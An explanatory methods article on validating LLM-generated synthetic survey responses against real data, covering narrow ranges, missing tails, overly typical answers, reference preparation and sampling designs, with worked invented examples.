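# Checking LLM-generated survey data against real distributions: narrow ranges, missing tails and lack of diversity

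## What is being checked, and the three ways it fails

Synthetic survey data are answers to survey questions that a large language model (LLM) writes in place of people. An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given. A researcher gives the model a description of a person, such as a married 45-year-old nurse with a middle income, then asks a survey question and records the answer. The description is called a *profile* and the simulated person a *synthetic respondent*. After a few thousand profiles, the researcher has a dataset of incomes, jobs and happiness scores that looks like the results of a real survey. To check whether it resembles a real population, the researcher needs *reference data*, which can be a real survey, a census or official figures on the same questions.

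People use LLMs to generate survey data mainly because real surveys are expensive and few people answer them. One provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to Tewari's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*. Verasight, a survey firm with its own stake in the matter, reports in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that roughly 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will complete an interview and that Gallup has begun to research simulated respondents. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, written by Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, lists three uses: trying out a questionnaire before fielding it, filling in answers that real respondents left blank, and producing synthetic data. A model that exposes a broken skip pattern in a questionnaire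 is useful even if its answers are unlike anybody's, but one that stands in for the respondents has to get the spread of their answers right.

Statistical offices already used "synthetic data" to mean altered copies of confidential records that they can release safely. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, distinguish the two kinds by their starting point. The older method starts from answers that people gave, whereas a language model starts from a profile and a question, so the link between profile and answer needs its own check against human data.

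### From silicon samples to the missing variation

The practice got its usual name, silicon sampling, from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*. They worked with GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, and they faced an obvious difficulty: people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of voters, so a model trained on their text inherits the wrong mix. Their solution was to borrow the mix of people from a real survey and to take only the replies from the model. With V for the vote and B for a person's background,

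P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backgrounds B,

where the survey supplies P(B) and the model supplies P(V | B).

The survey was the American National Election Study (ANES), a standard academic source on US public opinion. For each respondent in 2012, 2016 and 2020, the team wrote a short first-person text from up to ten facts, such as race, gender, age, party and church attendance. The text ended with an unfinished sentence about whom the person had voted for, and the team recorded the probability GPT-3 gave each candidate's name. The silicon sample put Mitt Romney's 2012 share at 39.1%, against 40.4% among the real respondents. Donald Trump's share was 43.2% against 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% against 41.2% in 2020. The generated votes matched the reported ones less often for pure independents than for other respondents. In 2020 they matched for only 53% of pure independents, about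 the rate expected by chance.

Argyle and colleagues saw the method as a cheap way to pilot question wording and choose measures before paying for human respondents. One of their three studies cost $29 in model fees. The method caught on, and *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) counts more than 1,300 citations. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) finds several startups and hundreds of papers devoted to the method, and remains baffled that anyone thinks it is a good idea.

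The vote comparison could not reveal a lack of variety, though. A two-party vote has only two possible answers, so once the percentage is right, the overall distribution is right too. Argyle and colleagues also declined to set numerical thresholds for how close is close enough, arguing that the right statistic depends on the data and the discipline.

A wider response scale made the lack of variation easier to see. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo the profiles of 7,530 ANES respondents, generated about thirty synthetic respondents for each, and asked how warmly each one felt toward various social and political groups, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Every generated average fell within one standard deviation of the human average. That is a loose standard, since a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's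 score lies from the average, but the ranking of the groups was also largely intact. However, the generated scores varied far less than the human ones on some questions, especially those about racial and religious groups.

Planning a study from synthetic data can lead researchers to recruit too few people. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many respondents a new study would need to detect a change since 2012 in the gap between how warmly partisans rate their own side and the other side. The gap had a standard deviation of 31.4 among real respondents and 16.1 among synthetic ones, and the model also exaggerated the change itself. For the usual 80% chance of detecting the change, the study would need 129 respondents based on the human data but only 16 based on the ChatGPT data, so a study planned from the synthetic data would be far too small. The synthetic data also distorted relationships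 between variables, with 48% of the regression coefficients (estimates of how an attitude varies with age, party and so on) differing significantly from their human counterparts.

Newer models still produce too narrow a range of answers. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) found that the spread in life satisfaction was 24 to 60% too small in six of them. An average can also match the real one when the data behind it are wrong. Hou and Wang point out that errors in the mix of profiles and errors in the replies for each profile can cancel out in the mean.

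### People, statuses and countries

An *individual value*, such as an income or a life-satisfaction score, belongs to one person or household and can take many values. Two real people with the same profile often give different answers, so the check should compare the whole distribution of answers across people. Argyle and colleagues likewise did not expect each synthetic respondent to match its human original.

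Statuses such as employed or unemployed also belong to one person, but their distribution is a single percentage. If a share p of people is unemployed, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which adds no information beyond p. The rare status can disappear from the generated data. If 5% of a labour force is unemployed, a model that returns "employed" for every profile is correct for 95% of individuals but produces a country without unemployment. The check therefore has to measure the share of people in each status, overall and within the groups where the rare status is concentrated, rather than how many individuals the model got right. Survey answers outside the main options can disappear in the same way. In a polling comparison by G. Elliott Morris and Verasight, quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), about 3% of people chose "don't know"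 and the models almost never did.

A *group-level value*, such as an unemployment rate or a country's average happiness, describes a whole country or region. Each place has an official or surveyed figure, so a checker can compare generated and real values country by country, and can also check whether the differences between countries are as large as they should be. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had four models predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries. After adjustment for income, health, education and employment, the real differences between countries ran from −2.1 to +1.0 points relative to the United States. The predicted differences mostly stayed between −0.5 and +0.5, even though each profile named the country.

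These levels are easy to mix up. Country averages always span a narrower range than individual scores because averaging removes most of the differences between people. A checker who compares generated averages with real individuals will therefore find a fault that isn't there. A model can also generate group percentages directly, in response to a question like "what share of adults would answer 8?" Hou and Wang treat these percentages as a forecast about the group, which becomes a set of respondents only after somebody specifies a rule for drawing them.

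### Two invented examples

Neither of the following examples comes from a real survey or a real model. They are small enough to work through by hand.

Example A is life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Score | Real people (%) | Generated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 | 5 |
| 6 | 12 | 28 |
| 7 | 19 | 50 |
| 8 | 22 | 17 |
| 9 | 11 | 0 |
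| 10 | 10 | 0 |

The mean is the sum of each score multiplied by its percentage, divided by 100. This is 679/100 = 6.79 for the real column and (25 + 168 + 350 + 136)/100 = 6.79 for the generated column.

Each column of percentages is a *distribution*, which shows how often each value occurs. The *cumulative distribution* is the running total, the share of people at or below each value. For the real data, the running totals are 3, 5, 9, 14, 26, 38, 57, 79, 90 and 100%. A *quantile* is the first value at which the running total reaches a given share. The 10% quantile of the real data is 4, because only 9% of people score 3 or lower while 14% score 4 or lower. The 50% quantile is the median, which is 7 in both columns, so the median is no better than the mean for detecting the problem.

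The *standard deviation* is the square root of the average squared distance of the values from their mean. Scores of 6 and 8 have a standard deviation of 1, while scores of 4 and 10 have the same mean, 7, but a standard deviation of 3.

A *tail* is the lowest or highest part of a distribution, beyond some cut-point. The cut-point has to come from the reference data. Every sample has a lowest tenth, however narrow its range, so a cut-point based on the generated values would always produce a tail. With a cut-point of 3 taken from the real data, the lower tail holds 9% of real people and none of the generated values.

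Example B is household income. Most incomes are modest, but a few are much higher. This shape is often described by the *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. The median is 60,000 in both the real and the generated data. The standard deviation of the natural logarithm of income is 0.8 in the real data and 0.4 in the generated data.

On a logarithmic scale, one standard deviation corresponds to multiplying or dividing by a fixed factor, here e^0.8 ≈ 2.23 for the real households and e^0.4 ≈ 1.49 for the generated ones. About two thirds of real households therefore have between 27,000 and 134,000, and about two thirds of generated households have between 40,000 and 90,000. The means do differ in this example, because the mean of a lognormal variable is its median times e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The mean is about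 82,600 for the real data and 65,000 for the generated data. Someone who compared the means would notice a discrepancy but couldn't tell whether the model had made every household a little poorer or had left out the rich ones.

### Range, tails and typical answers

*Range bias* means that most generated values fall in a narrower band than the real ones, or in a shifted one. *Missing tails* means that few or no generated values fall in the lowest or highest part of the real distribution or, for statuses, that a rare category is absent. *Too many typical answers*, often called lack of diversity, means that the most common answers appear more often than they do among real people.

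Example A has all of these faults. The generated scores range only from 5 to 8, both ends of the scale are empty, and half of the answers are 7. Real cases often look like this too. Dalloul and Pfeifer compared five models with household surveys on expected inflation. *LLM Survey Simulation, Synthetic Panels, and AI Across the Survey Lifecycle* (2026) reports that the models came within a percentage point of the average expectation, but almost none of their answers were more than three points from the most common one, compared with 44 to 70% of people's answers.

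It would be natural to conclude that one good test will catch everything. It won't, because each fault can occur alone.

Range bias can occur without either of the other two faults. If we move the incomes of the real households in example B halfway toward 60,000, leaving the poorest tenth and the richest tenth unchanged, the middle of the distribution becomes much too narrow. Both tails are still complete, and no single figure becomes more common, because different incomes stay different.

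We can create a missing tail in the real column of example A by moving the 3% who score 1 up to 3, and the 2% who score 2 up to 4. This removes the most dissatisfied people, who may be exactly the people a health ministry wants to find. Yet the mean rises by only a tenth of a point, the 10% and 90% quantiles are still 4 and 9, and the most common answer is still 8, with 22%.

Repetition can be even harder to detect, because a sample can pass checks of the average, the spread and the extremes and still repeat one answer too often. Suppose a model returned the percentages 3, 2, 4, 5, 14, 4, 31, 14, 13, 10 for scores 1 to 10. The mean is 6.79 and the standard deviation is also the same as in the real data. Scores 1 to 4 and score 10 have their correct shares, so the tails match too. But 31% of the answers are 7, while the most common answer in the real data has a share of only 22%.

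Language models can strongly favor a typical answer, as one game shows. Each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more if the pick is exactly one below the opponent's. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which language models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices ranged widely around a median of 17.

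Synthetic answers can also vary too little within groups even when the pooled sample looks varied. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic subgroups and to make some answers look nearly universal. If nearly all synthetic Democrats gave one answer and nearly all synthetic Republicans gave the opposite one, the pooled sample would show plenty of disagreement, but almost none within either party.

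## Choosing and preparing the real data

If the reference data and the generated data cover different populations, questions or years, the comparison can suggest a fault that doesn't exist or hide a real one. Before generating anything, the checker should choose the population, place and year, match the question and scale, apply the survey's weights, and work out how uncertain the reference figures are.

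### Preparing the reference, in order

The first thing to match is the population, because even "adults" has several meanings. Official US employment figures cover people aged 16 and over and exclude prisoners, nursing home residents and active-duty soldiers, while the Gallup World Poll, a yearly survey in more than 140 countries, starts at age 15. The reference also has to match whatever else the profiles mention. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four language models fill in an eight-question depression screen, scored from 0 to 24, and compared the results with a US health survey. Low-income synthetic patients scored 5.48 points higher than real low-income adults. But their profiles also mentioned Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, and real Medicaid members score higher than low-income adults overall. The gap fell to 4.21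 points when the reference was low-income adults on Medicaid, so 1.27 points of the apparent error came from the choice of reference.

The choice of survey years mattered about as much. The average real score was 2.98 in 2005–2018 and 3.97 in 2021–2023. Using the newer data shrank every gap by 0.86 to 1.28 points but didn't eliminate any of them. Some of the rise in the real score may be due to a change in method, since the later respondents answered on a computer instead of telling an interviewer, and people admit to more stigmatised symptoms that way.

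The next step is to give the model the survey question word for word, with the same answer options in the same order. Small differences can matter a great deal, as the happiness scales below show.

The next step is to apply the survey weights. A respondent's weight is roughly the number of people in the population they stand for. Gallup, for example, picks one adult per household, so people in large households are less likely to be chosen. Its weights correct for this and then adjust the sample to census totals for age, gender and, where possible, education. The weighted share of an answer is the sum of the weights of everyone who gave it, divided by the sum of all the weights. The cumulative distribution and the quantiles can be calculated from these shares.

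If the survey behind example A took half of its respondents from a poor region that holds only 20% of the population, its unweighted lower tail would be too large. Say 21% of people in that region score 3 or lower, compared with 6% elsewhere. The unweighted tail is (21 + 6)/2 = 13.5%, but the correct figure is 0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 6 = 9%. A model that matched the correct figure exactly would seem to have lost a third of the tail. Hou and Wang note that a comparison with unweighted complete cases applies only to those cases, which may differ from the population. Weights don't always change the conclusion, but it takes a weighted calculation to find out. When Powdthavee applied them to the comparison of how the spread of life satisfaction varies with income, the results barely changed. Gallup's weights are meant for estimates within a country, so anyone who pools countries has to decide separately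 how much each one counts.

A good test of the prepared file is to recompute a published figure from it. Before using the weighted data for anything new, Keough reproduced the published national rates of depression exactly (8.1% overall, 10.4% for women and 5.5% for men).

Finally, record the reference's own sampling error. Weighting and clustered interviews make a survey less precise than a simple random sample of the same size, and the *design effect* measures by how much. For a share p from n interviews,

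standard error = √(p(1 − p) × design effect / n).

Gallup's *Worldwide Research Methodology and Codebook* (2026) lists 1,000 interviews for Singapore in 2023 with a design effect of 1.99, so they give about the same precision as a simple random sample of 500. If 9% of such a sample scored 3 or lower, the standard error would be about 1.3 points and the 95% interval would run from roughly 6.5% to 11.5%. If 7% of the generated responses were 3 or lower, that would therefore not be evidence of a fault. Sampling error also contributes to the noise floor, which is the distance between two random samples of one population and is used later to set the pass mark.

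### Income

The prompt "What is your income?" doesn't specify the period, the currency, whose income to count, which sources to include, or whether to subtract tax. Gallup's interviewers ask for monthly household income before tax, in local currency, including wages, farming and money from relatives elsewhere. Gallup then calculates yearly and per-person figures and converts them to international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries.

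Mistakes in the unit are easy to catch. If the model gives monthly incomes and the reference is yearly, the median in example B drops from 60,000 to 5,000, but the standard deviation of log income stays the same, because dividing every income by 12 shifts every logarithm by the same amount. Mixing up household and personal income, or income before and after tax, is more troublesome because it changes the shape of the distribution. Many people have little or no income of their own but live in households with higher incomes, so correct household incomes will seem to lack a lower tail if the reference is personal income. Comparing pre-tax incomes with an after-tax reference can hide some of the missing spread. If a progressive tax narrows the real standard deviation of log income from 0.8 to 0.6, generated pre-tax incomes with a standard deviation of 0.4 will seem to have two thirds of the real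 spread, when they have only half.

The choice of year affects the tail of the income distribution more than the middle. The median US household income rose 2% between 2023 and 2024, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Top 15 states for high income households* (2025), while the number of households with incomes above $200,000 rose 12%, bringing them to 14% of all households. Someone who updates a 2023 file by raising every income 2% will still have too few rich households, and a model with the same shortage will appear to match the real data. Files that combine several years, such as the one described in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Public Use Microdata Sample (PUMS) Accuracy of the Data (2020-2024)*, which pools five yearly samples, blur these changes further.

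High incomes are a further problem because statistical offices alter them in public files to prevent people from being identified, a practice called *top-coding*. IPUMS CPS's *Income Components* documents three methods used in the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly US household survey whose yearly supplement covers income. Up to 1995, the Census Bureau replaced any value above a set maximum with that maximum. From 1996 to 2010, it replaced many high values with the average for high earners of the same sex, ethnic group and work pattern. Since 2011, it has swapped high values between people of similar income rank and rounded them to two significant digits. The American Community Survey, a larger US survey, still uses averages. Under the U.S. Census Bureau's *2023 PUMS Top Coded and Bottom Coded Values*, every wage at or above a state's threshold is replaced with the mean of those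 wages in that state.

Applying each method to the real households in example B, with a threshold of 150,000, gives the following.

| Data | Mean | 150,000 or more | Above 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, unaltered | 82,600 | 12.6% | 2.2% |
| Real, capped at 150,000 | 71,400 | 12.6% | 0% |
| Real, high values averaged | 82,600 | 12.6% | 0% |
| Real, high values swapped | about 82,600 | about 12.6% | about 2.2% |
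| Generated | 65,000 | 1.1% | 0% |

If the real data are capped or averaged, a checker who looks for households above 300,000 will find none in either the real or the generated data and wrongly conclude that the model has the right upper tail. Averaging also puts 12.6% of real households at a single income of about 239,000, so a model that spread rich households realistically would look wrong. The remedy in both cases is to set the cut-point at or below the threshold, where the table still shows the fault (12.6% against 1.1%), and to make no claim about higher incomes. Swapped data can be tested above the threshold. In practice, thresholds apply to components such as wages and interest, so household totals have no single ceiling and the checker has to look up the thresholds.

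People also round their incomes. Someone who earns 51,340 will often say 50,000, so real income data has spikes at round figures. A model that produces smooth incomes will lack those spikes, while one that repeats 60,000 far too often may go unnoticed because the real data has a spike there as well. It helps to compare the data twice, once as reported and once in bands centred on the round figures, such as 57,500 to 62,499. The tail also needs a careful definition, because "above 150,000" and "150,000 or more" can give noticeably different shares when many people report exactly 150,000.

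### Employment and unemployment

The official definition of unemployment excludes some people who are out of work. Under the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*, people count as unemployed if they had no job in the survey week, were available to start one, and had made an active effort to find one in the previous four weeks. People on temporary layoff don't need to have searched. Reading job advertisements without replying does not count as an active effort. Anyone who did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week counts as employed. People who are neither employed nor unemployed, including most students and pensioners, are outside the labour force.

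Interviewers work out employment status from several answers, whereas a synthetic respondent asked "Are you employed or unemployed?" has to choose a label. A person who wants a job but gave up looking two months ago might well choose "unemployed", though officially they are outside the labour force. A fair comparison would give the model the same series of questions or use a reference survey in which people chose their own label.

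The denominator causes even more trouble. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which excludes everyone who is neither working nor looking for work. In October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the United States had 7.07 million unemployed people, a labour force of 170.7 million and an adult population of 275.7 million. The rate was therefore 4.1%, but only 2.6% of adults were unemployed, with 59.3% employed and 38.1% outside the labour force. A synthetic sample of adults with 2.6% unemployed is correct, but compared with the official 4.1% it seems to be missing more than a third of its unemployed people. It is a worse mistake to accept a sample with 96% of adults employed and 4% unemployed, which matches the official rate but leaves out the 105 million adults outside the labour force.

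Comparisons between countries need a single definition. The International Labour Organization's *SDG indicator metadata* (2025) warns that counts from unemployment registers are not comparable with survey rates, and that its two series, based on standards from different conferences, should never be mixed. Under the newer standard, people who farm mainly to feed their own household no longer count as employed, which can change the rate a lot in poor countries. For its regional totals, the organization also uses regression to estimate rates for countries with missing data. These estimates vary less than real rates, so a reference built from them could make a model's narrow range across countries look normal. Definitions of full-time work also differ, with a threshold of 30 hours a week at Gallup and 35 at the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

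### Happiness scores

Most of the international data come from two questions. The World Happiness Report uses Gallup's ladder question, which asks people to imagine a ladder with steps from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best possible) and say which step they stand on. The World Values Survey, an academic survey repeated every few years, asks how satisfied people are with their life as a whole, from 1 (dissatisfied) to 10 (satisfied).

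People answer the ladder question and the World Values Survey question differently, and rescaling the scores doesn't correct for this. Converting with 1 + 0.9 × ladder score matches the endpoints and removes the roughly 11% increase in standard deviation caused by the ladder's longer scale, but the averages can still differ. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares the surveys, and its results show that World Values Survey averages are higher than ladder averages by 3.1 points in Bangladesh and 2.4 in China, but by at most 0.1 in Canada and the United States. A checker who tested the wrong reference on American data would therefore notice no problem, then mistake the difference between the surveys for a large model error in Bangladesh.

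Matching the question isn't always enough. African countries scored 1.8 points higher on life satisfaction in the World Values Survey than on nearly the same question in the Gallup poll. The safest reference is a single survey, with the question kept in its original wording and, as far as possible, its original place in the questionnaire.

Human answers on these scales also pile up at 0, 5 and 10, much more in some countries than in others. In one survey that asked the same people both questions, 14% of Egyptian respondents chose step 5 on the ladder and then gave 10 for satisfaction. Among Tanzanian respondents who chose step 0, nearly half as many gave 10 for satisfaction as gave 0. The study suggests that some people may be answering almost at random. So part of the spread and tails in the real data may be noise in how people answer. A model that doesn't reproduce this noise still fails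 as a source of survey data, but that alone would not prove that it misjudges how happy people are.

The real data must also describe the same level as the generated data, whether countries or individuals. A country's score in the World Happiness Report averages three years of interviews, usually with about 3,000 people. The free download contains these averages and their 95% intervals, which can be used to check generated country scores but don't show how individuals differ. The checker needs a file with one row per person to compare individuals. Powdthavee used the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which has life-satisfaction answers from 93,901 people.

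### Refusals and "don't know"

Some reference files include filled-in values for missing incomes. When a respondent can't or won't give a figure, Gallup's interviewers offer income ranges. Gallup then uses the income of a similar respondent, taken from within the range the original respondent chose, if they chose one. A separate variable marks these values, so a checker can leave them out and see whether the result changes. In several of Gallup's indexes, "don't know" and refusals count as 0, the same as an unfavourable answer. Dropping them only from the generated data would make the synthetic population look more content than the real one.

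Researchers can handle "don't know" answers and refusals consistently in two ways. They can keep them as categories in both the real and generated data, or remove them from both datasets, compare the remaining answers, and report separately how many each dataset lost. In either case, the model should have the same opportunity to decline that people had.

Removing a model's refusals can itself create a missing tail. Suppose a model would give the correct distribution in example A, except that it refuses every profile that mentions a severe illness, and that these profiles are 5% of the total, all with scores of 3 or lower. After removal, the lower tail holds 4 out of 95 answers, or 4.2%, instead of 9%. The values it did return are all correct, so the repair has to deal with the refusals. Repeating failed requests until each profile has an answer can conceal the problem, which is why the failures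 need counting. One of Keough's models returned an error on 21% of calls, and Keough left out the depression questionnaire's ninth item to avoid triggering refusals. (Telling a refusal from an answer in an unexpected format is a matter of parsing, which comes with drawing the sample.)

### Figures the model may already know

A model trained on web text has probably seen many published unemployment rates and happiness rankings. If it gives the right happiness score for Finland, it may have memorized the score, so the match is poor evidence that the model could produce a figure nobody has published. Country averages are the most likely to be memorized, because so many websites repeat them. The answer of one person with a particular age, job and income is much harder to recall, although the model may have seen the overall percentages for the question.

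A survey wave published after the model's training cut-off, the date at which its training text ends, is a harder test. For example, the US unemployment rate for November 2026 came out on 4 December, so a model trained before then could not have read it. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports a rate of 4%, against 4.1% in October, so a model that merely repeated October's figure would be off by only a tenth of a point. The generated figures should therefore have to be more accurate than the last value published before the cut-off, and the most informative cases are those where the real value changed.

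Happiness rankings also change slowly, partly because each score averages three years of surveys. According to Our World in Data's *Self-reported life satisfaction* (2026), the 2025 score covers 2023 to 2025, so it shares two of its three years with the 2024 score. If a country had been stable and its average then jumped by 0.6 in the newest year, the published score would rise by only 0.2. Single-year data, or two scores at least three years apart, avoid the overlap. The interview method can also change between waves, as it did in Keough's health survey, and the checker should look for that before treating a missed change as the model's error.

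Even a new survey wave doesn't protect the test if the answers reach the model some other way. Hou and Wang recommend holding out respondents, topics and survey waves according to how the researcher plans to use the model, and recording which human data went into its prompts or further training. A respondent's profile can also reveal the answer. If it states how happy the person is, a question about life satisfaction tests little more than whether the model can copy from the profile.

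## Drawing the synthetic sample

The same model can produce different data depending on how the researcher asks for them. In *ChatGPT vs Social Surveys*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 what share of Americans is Black, and it correctly answered about 12%. When they asked it to draw random Americans instead, 21 to 22.5% of the people in its samples were Black. Checking only the stated percentage would have missed this error, so the check has to prompt the model in the same way the researcher will when using it later.

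### Five ways to ask

To sample life satisfaction, as in example A, the researcher can ask for the score of one random adult and repeat the call 1,000 times. These are *independent requests*, because no call contains the result of another. In *batch generation*, a single call asks for a list of 1,000 scores. With one answer per profile, each call describes a different person and asks for that person's score. The researcher can also ask what percentage of adults would give each score, which yields a *stated distribution* but no respondents. Finally, the model can write a short program that draws the scores when a computer runs it.

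| Request | What the values reflect | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Independent requests | The model's default answers to the question | Drawing single values without profiles |
| Batch generation | How the model composes a list | Varied examples, such as test records for survey software |
| One answer per profile | Differences between profiles, plus any variation within them | Synthetic respondents |
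| Stated distribution | What the model can report about a population | Estimating percentages |
| Model-written code | The formula and parameters the model picked | Large sets of numbers whose general shape is known |

With some models, you can calculate the distribution of short answers from token probabilities instead of calling the model thousands of times. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, with A for yes and B for no. If the next token is A with probability 0.01 and B with probability 0.03, the model's share of yes answers is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.03) = 25%. Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities.

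The spread of repeated answers means something different for group-level values. If someone asks a model 1,000 times for Spain's unemployment rate, the spread shows how unstable the model's answer is and doesn't reflect any variation in Spain. The comparison with real data needs one value per country, perhaps averaged over a few calls.

### Independent requests and batches compared

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested independent requests and batches on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 15 distributions, from a 70/30 choice between two values to skewed and heavy-tailed shapes. The prompt named the distribution and its parameters, so the task required no knowledge of a real population. Each batch was a request for 1,000 values in one response, while the independent requests were 1,000 separate calls for one number each.

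They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare continuous values with 1,000 draws from standard numerical software. For whole numbers and categories they used the chi-square test, which compares how often each value occurs with how often it would be expected to. A model failed a distribution if a difference at least that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

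In batches, the median model passed one of the 15 distributions (7%). GPT-4o did best with six, and three models passed none. With independent requests, 10 of the 11 models passed none, and Llama 4 Scout passed only the 70/30 choice. Six of the other models missed the 70% share by 31 or 32 points, roughly the error a model would make by returning the likelier value every time. No model passed the exponential, gamma or Weibull distributions by either method, and these are skewed much like incomes.

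A test on 1,000 values can detect small errors, so failing it doesn't prove that the error is large. Zhao and colleagues also measured the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the values have to move to match the target, and it showed that the errors were large. For numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the distance was at least 0.15 for every model under independent requests, compared with 0.25 for a model that always answered 0.5. The best batches came within about 0.01 of the target.

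More calls don't solve the problem. For independent requests, the expected error is

E(N) = Δ + a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N,

where Δ is the distance between the model's own distribution and the target. A larger N measures the model's distribution more precisely without bringing it any closer to the target. In a further test with 50 to 2,000 values from a bell curve, two models failed at every sample size under independent requests. Their batches improved at first, then grew steadily worse beyond 1,000 values.

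Zhao and colleagues also ran a test closer to survey data. Six models each wrote 1,000 descriptions of a person in a coat, one per call. The prompt gave US Census percentages for gender and race, along with a mean height of 169 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. It also stated that about 95% of heights should fall between 149 and 189 cm.

| | Target | Results across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 49.5% | 2.8% to 75.0% |
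| Hispanic | 20.0% | 0% to 42.9% |
| Race "other" | 3.4% | 0% to 0.3% |
| Mean height | 169 cm | 171.3 to 173.0 cm |
| Standard deviation of height | 10 cm | 0.9 to 5.6 cm |

The average heights are within 4 cm of the target, but the spread is at best a little over half of what the prompt asked for, and the rarest racial category is almost absent. Generating several attributes at once doesn't explain this, because when five models generated one attribute at a time, the standard deviation of height was still only 0.7 to 6.7 cm, and just one of 20 comparisons passed (DeepSeek's 51.9% men).

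Survey prompts, unlike these, normally don't give the target distribution and often include a profile. The study therefore tests only how well the model draws values, while a survey sample can also contain errors from what the model has learned about the population. Later models have the same weakness. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.5 Flash 1,024 times to pick one of four computer servers to inspect, each with equal probability. It picked one particular server about once in a thousand calls instead of once in four.

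### Why values in a batch are not independent

When a model writes a list, the values already on it influence the next one. If 7 has come up often, a different number becomes more likely. This self-correction probably explains why batches did better in the dice study, but it also means the values are not independent.

When Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for 1,024 random digits, the list repeated itself about every ten values. When they asked for batches of values from a bell curve, the first value in each batch always fell within a very small range. The lists were also often the wrong length.

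Standard significance tests assume independent draws. The standard error of a mean, which is its typical sampling error, is then s/√n for n values with standard deviation s. If pairs of values have an average correlation of ρ, it becomes

standard error = (s/√n) × √(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 1,000 values, a correlation of 0.01 between them makes the standard error 3.3 times as large. A negative correlation makes it smaller, and the data then look more regular than a random sample would. For example, if a model writes the digits 0 to 9 in order 100 times, each digit appears exactly 100 times, so the chi-square statistic is 0 and the list passes the test even though it isn't random.

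Something similar probably happened in the GPT-3.5 study. Zhou and colleagues generated 200 people in ten batches and used analysis of variance to check whether the batches differed. Its F statistic averages about 1 for independent random batches. They got values of 0 for gender, 0.12 for education and 0.19 for age, and took the lack of significant differences as evidence that the batches were independent. But the batches were too similar, since independent draws would give an F as low as 0.12 only about once in a thousand tries.

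Batches can also differ too much from one another, because one early value or phrase can influence the rest of a batch. Suppose ten batches of 100 scores put an average of 9% of people in the lower tail of example A, but the share varies between batches with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The standard error is 0.9 points if we treat the scores as 1,000 independent draws, but 6/√10 = 1.9 points if we calculate it from the ten batch shares. The 1,000 scores therefore estimate the share about as precisely as 230 independent ones would.

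The solution is to generate many batches and treat each batch as one observation. The researcher calculates the share or standard deviation in each batch and uses the differences between batches to estimate the uncertainty. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security* (2026) describes such a design, in which each model generated a group matching a survey of 20 practitioners and repeated the task ten times. Plotting the values in the order they arrived also helps, because repeating patterns don't show up in a table of percentages.

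Independent requests avoid the problem as long as the calls share no conversation history, memory or fixed random seed. The values can still be unrealistic, since a thousand separate calls can all return 7.

### One answer per profile

Profiles add variety, because a sick unemployed person and a healthy well-paid one should get different scores. But the model also has to reproduce the variation among people with the same profile. Suppose the profiles explain 15% of the variance (the squared standard deviation) of life satisfaction. A model that always returned the correct average for each profile would produce a standard deviation only √0.15 ≈ 39% as large as the real one.

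In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan (2026) built separate synthetic respondents from 2,414 real participants in the World Values Survey. The synthetic answers clustered on a single option, even though the real participants were varied. Asking the model once for the whole distribution produced a more realistic spread.

The method used to collect each profile's answer also affects the results. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods, using ten models, four political surveys from the United States and Germany, and 32 million simulated responses. Some methods read the probability of the first token. Others restricted the model to the valid options, asked it to reason first, or had it write freely and then classified the text. On the German election surveys, scores for matching individual voters differed by more than 0.35 on a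 scale from 0 to 1, even among setups that beat a random reshuffling of the human answers.

Restricting the model to the valid options generally worked best for matching individual people, while asking for a percentage for every option, separately for each profile, best matched the distribution of answers within groups. The results differ because always giving the most likely answer works well for individuals but removes rare answers from the group. To turn the percentages into respondents, the researcher can draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each profile. If the model gives a profile a 5% chance of unemployment, the researcher records "unemployed" when the number is below 0.05.

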